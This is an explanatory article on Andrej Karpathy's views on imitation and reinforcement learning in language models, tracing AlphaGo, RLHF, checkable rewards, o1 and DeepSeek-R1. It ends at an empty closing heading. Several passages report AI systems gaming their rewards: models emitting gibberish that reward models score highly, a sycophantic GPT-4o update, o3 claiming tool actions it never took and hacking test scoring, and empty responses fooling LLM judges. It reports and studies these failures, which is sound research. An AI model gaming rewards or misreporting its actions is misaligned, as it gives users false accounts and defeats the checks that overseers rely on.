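# Andrej Karpathy on imitation and reinforcement learning in language models

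## Imitation, trial and error, and AlphaGo

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI who joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on pretraining (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Since 2024 he has argued that language models learned mostly by imitating people and lacked the trial-and-error stage that made the Go program AlphaGo superhuman. When stronger trial-and-error training reached language models in 2025, he called that terrible too, though better than imitation alone.

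Both ways of learning start with a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next step. The steps are legal moves for a Go program, and for a language model they are tokens, which are words or word fragments.

In *imitation learning*, the training procedure takes a situation and what a person did in it, and adjusts the network's weights to make that action slightly more probable. The procedure doesn't check whether the action was good, so if the people in the data share a bad habit, the network learns it too.

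In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the network takes the steps itself. It makes a complete attempt at the task (called a rollout), such as a whole game or a whole written solution, and receives a *reward*, a number for how well the attempt went. Training then makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more probable and the steps of low-scoring ones less probable. Nobody has to demonstrate the right step, so RL can in principle find steps that nobody knows, but it needs a way to score each attempt.

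In early 2024 the standard recipe for a chatbot had three stages:

1. Pretraining, by far the largest, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text.
2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on example conversations and solutions, so that it answers in the same way.
3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and a second network, the reward model, scores them by predicting which answers people would prefer.

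Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation. RLHF fits the definition of RL, but Karpathy's complaint that it is "barely RL" depends on a comparison with AlphaGo.

### How AlphaGo learned

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the four-part method used instead by AlphaGo, a program built at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory.

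The first is imitation. The team took about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server and trained a network to predict the move that the human had made. Writing $s$ for the position, $a$ for the human's move and $\sigma$ for the network's weights, each update has the form

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

which means: shift the weights in whatever direction most increases the probability of the human's move. The best version picked the expert's move in 57.0% of unseen positions, against 44.4% for the best earlier work. That version averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which made it too slow for actual play. The network inside the program that played real matches scored 55.4%.

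The second part is RL. The team copied the imitating network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The update was

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $\rho$ stands for the copy's weights, $t$ numbers the moves and $z_t$ is the final result for the player who moved. Set beside the imitation rule, this is nearly the same formula. Two things have changed: the move $a_t$ is now the network's own, and the result multiplies the whole expression, so that moves from won games become more probable and moves from lost games less. Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, an interview with one of AlphaGo's engineers, has the same account in plain words. Every move of a won game gets the same push, blunders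 included, and only the average over a great many games separates the good moves from the bad.

This stage ran for 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 graphics processors. The imitation stage had taken about three weeks on the same number. The RL network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating network. It also won 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, while Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move. An earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi, though some of that gap presumably exists because the RL network started from a better imitator.

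The third part is a *value network*, which takes a position and estimates who will win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share one result. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team instead generated more than 30 million games of self-play, using the RL network for the later moves, and trained the value network on a single position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

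Last comes *tree search*, which happens during play. AlphaGo explores possible continuations one at a time, thousands of times per move. At each point in the tree it follows the move with the highest sum of two terms, $Q + u$. $Q$ is the average evaluation of everything found so far behind that move. $u$ is a bonus for exploring:

$$u = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a policy network (one that proposes moves) assigned to the move beforehand, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of times it has tried any move in that position, and $c$ is a constant. The search tries moves with a high $P$ early, and a move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more often. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and also by playing the game out to the end with a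 small, very fast network, then averages the two results. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

This program, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a larger version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

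### Where the strength came from

It is tempting to compress all this into "imitate people, then surpass them with RL". Two facts get in the way.

One concerns the $P$ in the search formula. The RL network was much the stronger player, so one would expect the team to have used it to propose moves. They used the imitating network, because AlphaGo played better that way. Silver and colleagues offer a guess at the reason: people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. A search needs variety, since it can check the candidates itself. The RL network's contribution reached the board only indirectly, through the value network that had learned from its games. (A value network derived from the RL player did work better than one derived from the imitator.)

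The 2016 paper's ratings allow a rough estimate of how much each part contributed. The team rated several cut-down versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of the time. The imitating network without search rated 1,517. Adding search, with positions judged only by the fast playouts, raised the rating to 2,416. Every network in that version had learned from human moves, and it was already stronger than any rival program. Adding the value network brought the full program to 2,890. So in the published system, everything learned from self-play added about 470 points, and search on top of imitation added about 900. These estimates depend on the order in which the parts are added, and the program that later faced Lee Sedol relied more heavily on self-play. Still, anyone who calls the 2016 AlphaGo a triumph of RL over imitation has to account for the large gain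 from search.

The other fact, which points the opposite way, is that AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Google DeepMind (2017) announced it in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that starts from random weights and both proposes moves and predicts the winner. In every position of every self-play game, the program runs a tree search guided by the current network. The search nearly always produces better move probabilities than the network proposed. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and predict the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

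The move-choosing half of this training is formally imitation, because the network learns to copy the moves it would choose with 1,600 simulations of lookahead. Each move therefore gets its own target instead of sharing the game's final result, which makes it easier to work out which moves deserved credit.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under match conditions. The team also trained an identical network on human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

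Zero also had a different network design from the older program, so the 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of learning from human games. In the team's own tests, using a newer type of network and merging two networks into one each added around 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as Zero but started with human games, though it also kept some handcrafted features. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

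| Version | Human games in training | Best-known result | Elo rating (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | Beat Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

So human data turned out to be unnecessary in Go, and perhaps slightly harmful. AlphaGo Zero still needed perfect knowledge of the rules to simulate what follows from a move, and a scoring rule to determine who had won. Without search, the network trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of only 3,055, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui.

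### Move 37

This system produced its best-known move, move 37, in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul in March 2016. No commentator expected the stone where AlphaGo placed it, and one took it for a mistake. Lee needed nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Antonoglou recalled in the Sequoia Capital interview that AlphaGo's own engineers at first thought the program had made an error. AlphaGo won the game. Hassabis (2026), one of DeepMind's founders, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone proved to be in exactly the right place.

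After the game David Silver, who led the project, went back to the program's calculations. According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a report from the match, he found that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand. Google gave the same figure in its statement after the match. (The report from Seoul also describes AlphaGo's reward as territory on the board. In the 2016 paper it is only the win or the loss, so a victory by half a point counts as much as a rout.)

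The figure is the $P$ of the search formula, the output of a network trained to predict human moves. The network gave move 37 a low probability, but the rest of the system outweighed it. The formula explains how the search can reach such an unlikely move. With the constant from the Fan Hui match, $c = 5$, and 100,000 simulations already run from the position, an untried move with $P = 0.0001$ would have a bonus of about 0.16, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1. A favourite with $P = 0.3$ that had already received half the simulations would have a bonus of about 0.01. If the favourite looks only slightly better than even, the search will try the unlikely move. One visit halves that move's bonus, though, so it gets more visits only if the evaluations behind it are high.

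The evaluations of move 37 must have outweighed its low probability, since AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* also concludes that the action value, the $Q$ of the formula, must have been very high. This is an inference from AlphaGo's design, not from its search records. It doesn't show how much the value network contributed and how much the fast playouts did. The difference matters because, in the published design, the playout network had learned from human games and the value network had not. For the Lee Sedol match, the team had trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and had repeated the process several times. Self-play is therefore the most likely source of the high evaluation, but AlphaGo needed search to find the move and to support that evaluation with thousands of simulated continuations.

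The one-in-ten-thousand figure is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a good predictor of human play will give almost no chance to many of the hundreds of legal moves on the board. Nearly all of these improbable moves are bad, and move 37 was unusual because it was strong. People find such moves too. In the fourth game Lee Sedol played move 78, which Google also estimated at one in ten thousand. AlphaGo misjudged it as a mistake, and Lee won the game.

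## RLHF as "barely RL", and the arrival of checkable rewards

At a Sequoia Capital event in March 2024, shortly after Karpathy left OpenAI, someone asked him whether models that predict the next word could ever turn into something like a physicist with new ideas. According to the transcript, *Making AI accessible with Andrej Karpathy and Stephanie Zhan*, he replied that the field had only done imitation, "step one of AlphaGo", and had not yet done step two, the RL that he credited with making AlphaGo superhuman.

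Karpathy also objected that when a person writes out the ideal solution to a maths problem, the steps are sized for people. Some are trivial for the model, while others are leaps it can't follow, and everything after such a leap is of little use to it. He wanted models to practise on problems and find out what works for them. A model that is bad at four-digit addition should learn to use a calculator, but the person writing the solution may not know it needs one. He compared this practice to working through the exercises in a textbook, which language models had so far only read.

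Karpathy said RLHF was too weak to count as RL, although it might look like the missing practice because the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. He explained his reasons in August.

### AlphaGo trained on human preferences

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, his post of August 2024, Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo the way companies train chatbots. Labellers look at two board positions and choose the one they like better. After perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, the team trains a reward model to predict the choices. The RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the standard formula for turning choices into scores:

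$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two options. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that people prefer A. If A leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices. The Go program then learns by RL to reach positions with high scores.

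Karpathy called such a score a "vibe check" and thought the program would never get far. A position that people like isn't necessarily a winning one, so the reward is only a proxy for the real goal. He considered another problem much worse. The reward model is a huge neural network trained on a limited set of positions. Some bad positions outside that set happen to get a very high score, and RL soon leads the program to these adversarial examples because it favours whatever scores highly.

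He saw the same two problems in chatbots. Their reward models score what raters tend to like, which may not be what solves the user's problem. If training goes on too long, the chatbot may start answering many prompts with something like "The the the the the", which for some reason gets an excellent score. Developers can add that example to the reward model's training data, but further training then turns up a different one, so they stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Lambert describes the same symptom in *OpenAI's o3*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, where he recalls over-trained RLHF models repeating random tokens and gibberish.

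Karpathy still considered RLHF worth doing. His favourite reason was that choosing a good answer is often much easier than writing one. Most labellers would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several. He added that RLHF can reduce made-up facts if the reward model is good enough to detect them and score them low. RLHF arguably also eases his worry from March, because the model generates the candidate answers and nobody has to guess what size of step suits it. All of this depends on labellers recognising the better answer.

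### What happens when training goes on too long

Researchers at OpenAI had measured this kind of failure two years before the post. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They scored pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, as many as in Karpathy's example, and they kept a tenth of them for testing.

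They used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they trained a language model with RL to raise its proxy score, and tracked its gold score as well.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too at first, then peaked and fell. This curve fitted it well:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. It follows that $R$ peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. So if the curve holds that far out, moving the model about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point eliminates the gain.

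Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which means a later peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

The fall in the gold score after its peak is the result relevant to Karpathy's argument. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers drifting away from the proxy's training data, as Karpathy does. Their experiment can't test his other point, that what people like differs from what is correct, because they define the goal as whatever the gold model prefers.

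Developers usually guard against over-optimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The model stopped at an earlier point on the same curve, and the penalty did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues warned that other training settings might give a different result.

Karpathy's claim that new adversarial examples keep turning up is harder to settle. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers retrained the reward model $k$ times during optimization, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same in every round, the gold score at distance $d$ would be higher by $\beta d \log k$. Taken literally, the formula implies that the best achievable score grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but they expected the formula to break down at some point.

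Later evidence is less favourable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model trained only on an expert model's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of RL in every round, although each update briefly corrected it. This is close to what Karpathy described. But a reward model also trained on the expert's written comments held up considerably better, so the limit depends on how much information the feedback carries.

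Collecting more ordinary comparisons helps surprisingly little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Instead of RL training, they sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt and picked the one the proxy scored highest. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million would raise it by only 18%.

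The experiments support Karpathy on adversarial examples, though "a few hundred or a few thousand steps" is a rule of thumb, and better feedback can extend it. It's less clear that he was right to call them the worse problem, since gibberish is easy to notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that agreed with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert traces this to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in comparison trials preferred it. These checks missed a failure of the proxy itself, because people liked answers that were bad for them.

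### Is RLHF really RL?

RLHF is reinforcement learning by the usual definition, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point to argue against treating it as supervised fine-tuning with a different formula. In its simplest form, RLHF uses the same update as AlphaGo, with the reward model's score in place of the game's result.

Lambert compares three forms of RL, which helps show where the disagreement lies. In one of them, RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for example by comparing the model's final answer with the known answer or by running tests on code.

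| | Classical RL | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | The environment | A learned model of preferences | A direct check |
| Do actions change the situation the learner faces? | Yes | No | No |
| When the reward comes | After each step | After the whole answer | After the whole answer |
| Main difficulty | Balancing new actions against known good ones | Over-optimisation | Carrying over to other tasks |

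RLHF and RLVR depart from classical RL in the same two ways: the environment does nothing between the prompt and the score, and the reward comes only at the end. If the first disqualified RLHF, it would also disqualify RLVR. The second can't be disqualifying, since AlphaGo was also rewarded only when the game was over. RLHF and RLVR differ in where the reward comes from. Both of Karpathy's objections concern the reward, so "barely RL" is best read as a complaint that the reward is too poor to train against for long.

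Finbarr Timbers, a former DeepMind researcher, had a different reason for saying that RLHF isn't true RL. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Finbarr Timbers on the "We are So Back" Era*, from December 2024, he said that interesting RL involves exploration, the discovery of something that wasn't in the data. He also pointed out that a developer could build something like ChatGPT with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of RL. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Lambert estimates that it gets at least about 80% of the final performance. I think this is a stronger argument than the one about adversarial examples, because if most of the benefit remains without RL, RL wasn't contributing much.

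Lambert accepts much of the case against the reward, and in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* he calls over-optimisation unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model. But he rejects the idea that preference training only changes a chatbot's style. In Tülu 3, a family of open models he helped to build, the preference stage also improved maths, coding and instruction following. That stage used DPO, however, so the result supports learning from preferences more than it supports RL.

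### "The average data labeler"

In November 2024 Karpathy applied this argument to someone's suggestion to ask an AI how to run the government. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) excerpted, he replied that people have an inflated idea of what "asking an AI" means. The models learn basically by imitating human labellers, he wrote, so it is more like asking "the average data labeler". A chatbot's list of the top ten sights in Amsterdam, for example, resembles what a labeller wrote for a similar question. For advice on government, he suggested, one might as well pay somebody ten dollars to look into it for half an hour, following the company's 100-page labelling instructions.

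Karpathy made an exception for specialised subjects. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* reports that companies hire doctors to answer medical questions and mathematicians to answer mathematical ones. The model can then imitate how experts answer, even on questions no expert has answered, though it may lack the knowledge or reasoning to get them right.

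The slogan gives RLHF too little credit, by Karpathy's own account from August. If labellers are better at choosing between answers than at writing them, a chatbot trained on their choices should write better than they do. The slogan was also going out of date, because OpenAI had released a model trained in another way two months earlier.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

At the end of the August post, Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" RL on a production language model in an open domain and at scale. A win at Go is easy to check and impossible to fake, but he asked how anyone could objectively reward summarising an article, answering a vague question about installing software, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. He added that whoever solved this would have a real chance of beating people at open-ended problem solving.

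Five weeks later, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with large-scale RL to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its results kept improving with more RL and more time to reason. OpenAI didn't publish the method, and many people suspected that it involved an AlphaGo-style tree search. Lambert told Timbers in the Interconnects interview that he had come to think it was just RL on a very large scale.

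DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a recipe in January 2025. Its R1-Zero experiment skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied RL directly to a pretrained model. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and a further reward for keeping to the required format. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model for this, because it expected large-scale RL to exploit one. Each answer's reward $r_i$ then became an advantage:

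$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training uses the same advantage for every token in an answer, making each token more or less probable. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains that nobody tells the model which reasoning steps to take.

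R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% before RL to 71.0% after it. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model also began to recheck its work and try other approaches, without being fine-tuned on human examples of this.

Checkable rewards also allowed longer training. Lambert reports that the RL run for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and that performance was still rising when the team had to stop. By December 2025 Karpathy was calling RLVR the new major stage of training, in a review that Willison (2025) quoted.

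Karpathy responded enthusiastically to R1 in January 2025. He wrote that trial and error lies behind almost every shocking result in deep learning, and that R1's problem-solving habits could not have come from imitation, because human labellers wouldn't know what such habits should look like for a model. He had made this argument in his Sequoia talk, and R1 now gave him an example. The next day he defined a "move 37" as an action that is new, surprising and, in hindsight, brilliant even to experts. He wrote that only large-scale RL, not imitation of experts, could produce one, and he didn't think language models had produced an equivalent yet. Whether RL created R1's habits or drew out ones that pretraining had already put there is a separate dispute.

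### How open is the domain?

o1 and R1 met most of Karpathy's challenge, since both were production models and the RL was large-scale with a reward that didn't depend on anyone's taste. The open domain is where they fell short. Competition problems have known answers, and code can run against tests. Of his four examples, only the translation from Java to Python clearly fits that description. A summary or a joke has no answer key.

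Early evidence was mixed on whether training on checkable problems also made models better at other tasks. Lambert found that DeepSeek's preview of R1 in late 2024 handled little besides maths, while o1-preview handled almost any question. When his team ran RLVR on Tülu 3 for days, the maths scores held up but results in other areas got worse. DeepSeek's finished R1 handled ordinary requests better than R1-Zero, but for those requests DeepSeek went back to supervised examples and RLHF, using reward models that predict human preferences.

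A program's check is also easier to fool than the rules of Go. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, learned to use tools such as web search through RL on mostly checkable tasks. Interconnects collected reports that o3 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't taken, and that it tended to hack the scoring of its tests. Lambert guesses that some fake tool calls passed as real during training and earned a reward.

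## How little RL learns from each attempt: the 2025 criticism

In August 2025 the company Prime Intellect launched a public hub for sharing *environments*, the practice worlds in which a model acts and sees the results. Karpathy welcomed it in a post that timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that pretraining needed internet text, supervised fine-tuning needed example conversations, and RL needs environments. The hard part, he said, is once again collecting a large, varied and good set. He also wrote that a model that can act and see the results might do a lot better than "statistical expert imitation".

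At the end of the post, he said he was bullish on environments but bearish on RL itself, because he found reward functions "super sus" and doubted that people solve intellectual problems by RL. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he still ranked RL above supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, and expected the use of RL to keep growing.

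Two months later he gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that RL is terrible, but that everything the field had before was much worse.

### Three right answers out of a hundred

His example is a maths problem with a known answer. The model makes a hundred attempts in parallel, and three of them end in the right answer. RL then makes every token of those three attempts more probable, including any wrong steps taken before the solution. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields a single number, which training spreads over everything the model did.

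In its plain form the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of attempt $i$, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token, $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group. It is AlphaGo's self-play rule with "reward minus group average" in place of the game's result. (DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation, which in this example would make both of the weights below about six times larger.)

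With three successes in a hundred attempts, $\bar r$ is 0.03. Every token of a correct attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.03 = +0.97, and every token of a wrong one gets 0 − 0.03 = −0.03. The weight does not depend on $t$, so a clever step and a blunder in the same attempt get the same weight.

The straw's width is easy to calculate. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides at most

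$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 0.19 bits at a success rate of 3%, and 1 bit at 50%, which is the maximum. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the hundred attempts come to a million tokens, and their results carry about 19 bits between them. Three typed letters take up more than that in a text file. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* arrives at roughly 3 bits per token for pretraining, judging by the approximate size of GPT-4 and its training data.

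Patel worked out a similar comparison in a post of November 2025, and Patel went through it again in an interview the following May. Suppose an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to complete "The sky is". Supervised learning shows it the word "blue", which is worth $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the less the model expected the word, the more it learns. With RL it has to guess, and it would need something like 100,000 guesses to hit "blue" once. The two formulas give:

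| Chance of the right answer | Bits from being shown it | Bits from one guess and a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 3% | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

So RL is close to useless until something else has raised the success rate. Karpathy saw this in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Rewards came so rarely that it could not learn. Developers now train such agents on top of a pretrained language model.

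### Noise and cost

On average, RL doesn't teach bad habits, though Karpathy's description makes it sound as though it does. Suppose a third of all attempts, right and wrong alike, contain the same useless detour. One of the three right attempts then pushes the detour up by 0.97, while about 32 of the 97 wrong ones push it down by 0.03 each, which cancels the upward push. If the detour made failure more likely, it would appear in a larger share of the wrong attempts, and the net push would be negative.

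A single group contains only three right attempts. About a quarter of the time, two or more of these will contain the detour by luck, and training will then reinforce it. Karpathy was right to call the signal noisy. The update points the right way on average, but the errors cancel out only over a great many attempts, which are expensive to run.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has built his own Go program on AlphaGo's principles, gave Patel an example of how bad this can get. Two evenly matched copies of a program play a hundred games of 300 moves each. One copy wins 51 of them because it happened to play a better move than usual in one game. Training on the winner's games means looking for one informative move among 30,000.

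Longer attempts make the update noisier. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that with one reward for $T$ tokens, the variance of the update contains $T$ terms for single tokens and $T(T-1)/2$ for pairs. An attempt of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs. In the worst case, where the tokens' contributions all vary together, the variance therefore grows with the square of the length.

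RL's success is puzzling given how little it learns from each attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining almost never does. It speculates that this is because the few bits RL learns from are all about whether the model solved the problem, while most of what a model learns by predicting every token has little to do with that. One piece of supporting evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though it provides a signal at every token.

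An experiment at the AI company Thinking Machines is consistent with both sides of the argument. In *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, John Schulman and his colleagues tested how many trainable parameters RL needs. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. For each weight matrix $W$, the add-on is a product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the model uses $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the add-on for a model with 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the model's total.

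They trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the run provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The rank-1 add-on learned as well as full training did, but in supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank add-ons ran out of capacity and did worse than full training. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero run provided 5.3 million bits, which would also fit in a small add-on.

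The researchers had predicted this result from the information argument, which counts in Karpathy's favour. But a small add-on would also be enough if a pretrained model needed only a small change to become good at maths, as the "well aimed" explanation assumes. *How Can LLM RL Work* accepts that a few bits, though enough to adjust a strong model, could never teach a model language from scratch.

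### A better target for every move

In 2024 Karpathy had described AlphaGo's RL as the step language models lacked. But the self-play stage of the 2016 program had the same limitation, since every move in a game was trained on the same final result. Its one advantage was that games between players of similar strength are hard to predict, so each result provided close to a full bit of information.

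AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem because its search gave every move a target. Jang told Patel that this target also carries more information than a single best move, since it includes the search's probabilities for all the candidate moves. The program could also learn from the start, even if it had never beaten anyone, because the search only had to improve on the current network.

Jang gave two reasons why this is hard to copy in language. First, the search in Go can stop after a few moves because a value network can estimate who will win an unfinished game, but nobody has an equally reliable way to evaluate unfinished reasoning. Second, the search formula relies on trying the same move many times and shrinking its bonus with each visit, but a line of thought can continue in so many ways that a language model will hardly ever produce the same continuation twice. He didn't rule out that some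 form of search will return, and it seemed to him a more natural fit for mathematics than for a business negotiation.

### Why not grade the steps?

If one number at the end is too little, the obvious remedy is to score the steps as well, which researchers call *process supervision*. Jang's erratum shows why that would help. With a reward at each step, the update can credit a token only with the rewards that come after it and leave out the earlier ones, which it couldn't have influenced. That lowers the variance. (He had said the opposite on the podcast, and wrote the erratum to correct it.)

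Patel asked Karpathy why the approach hadn't become standard. Karpathy replied that checking a final answer is a simple comparison, but nobody has a good automatic way to give partial credit for a partial solution. Many labs use another language model as the grader. That model has billions of parameters, so it has the same weakness he had described in RLHF's reward models.

He recalled a case in which a language model graded solutions to maths problems. Training went well, and then the reward jumped to a perfect score. The researchers read the solutions and found that they began sensibly, then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on anything like this and gave it 100%. As with RLHF, retraining the judge on the string would leave other blind spots. Karpathy now thought that repeated retraining might make them harder to find, though he wasn't sure.

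The judge in his story graded whole solutions, so the story isn't strictly an example of process supervision. Grading every step would give the model more chances to find a blind spot in the judge.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report much the same problem in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's response matched it. During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They were mostly openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them, but the judge kept accepting them.

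The team then gave ten such empty responses, some just a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time, although Claude 4 accepted the "step by step" opener 4% of the time. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help.

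Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem with extra training data. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten test strings, which were not in the training data. The larger judge still accepted about 5% of bare full stops and commas on one set of general reasoning questions. The smaller judge also agreed closely with human graders, so it hadn't just learned to reject everything.

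This is more encouraging than Karpathy's "infinity" of adversarial examples would suggest, since one round of retraining also worked against strings the judges had never seen. But it doesn't show how the judges would perform against a model that keeps searching for new strings over thousands of steps. Karpathy's estimates of how long a judge stays reliable are rough. He told Patel that 10 or 20 steps might work but 100 or 1,000 would not, whereas in 2024 he had said RLHF could run for a few hundred or a few thousand.

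### How people learn

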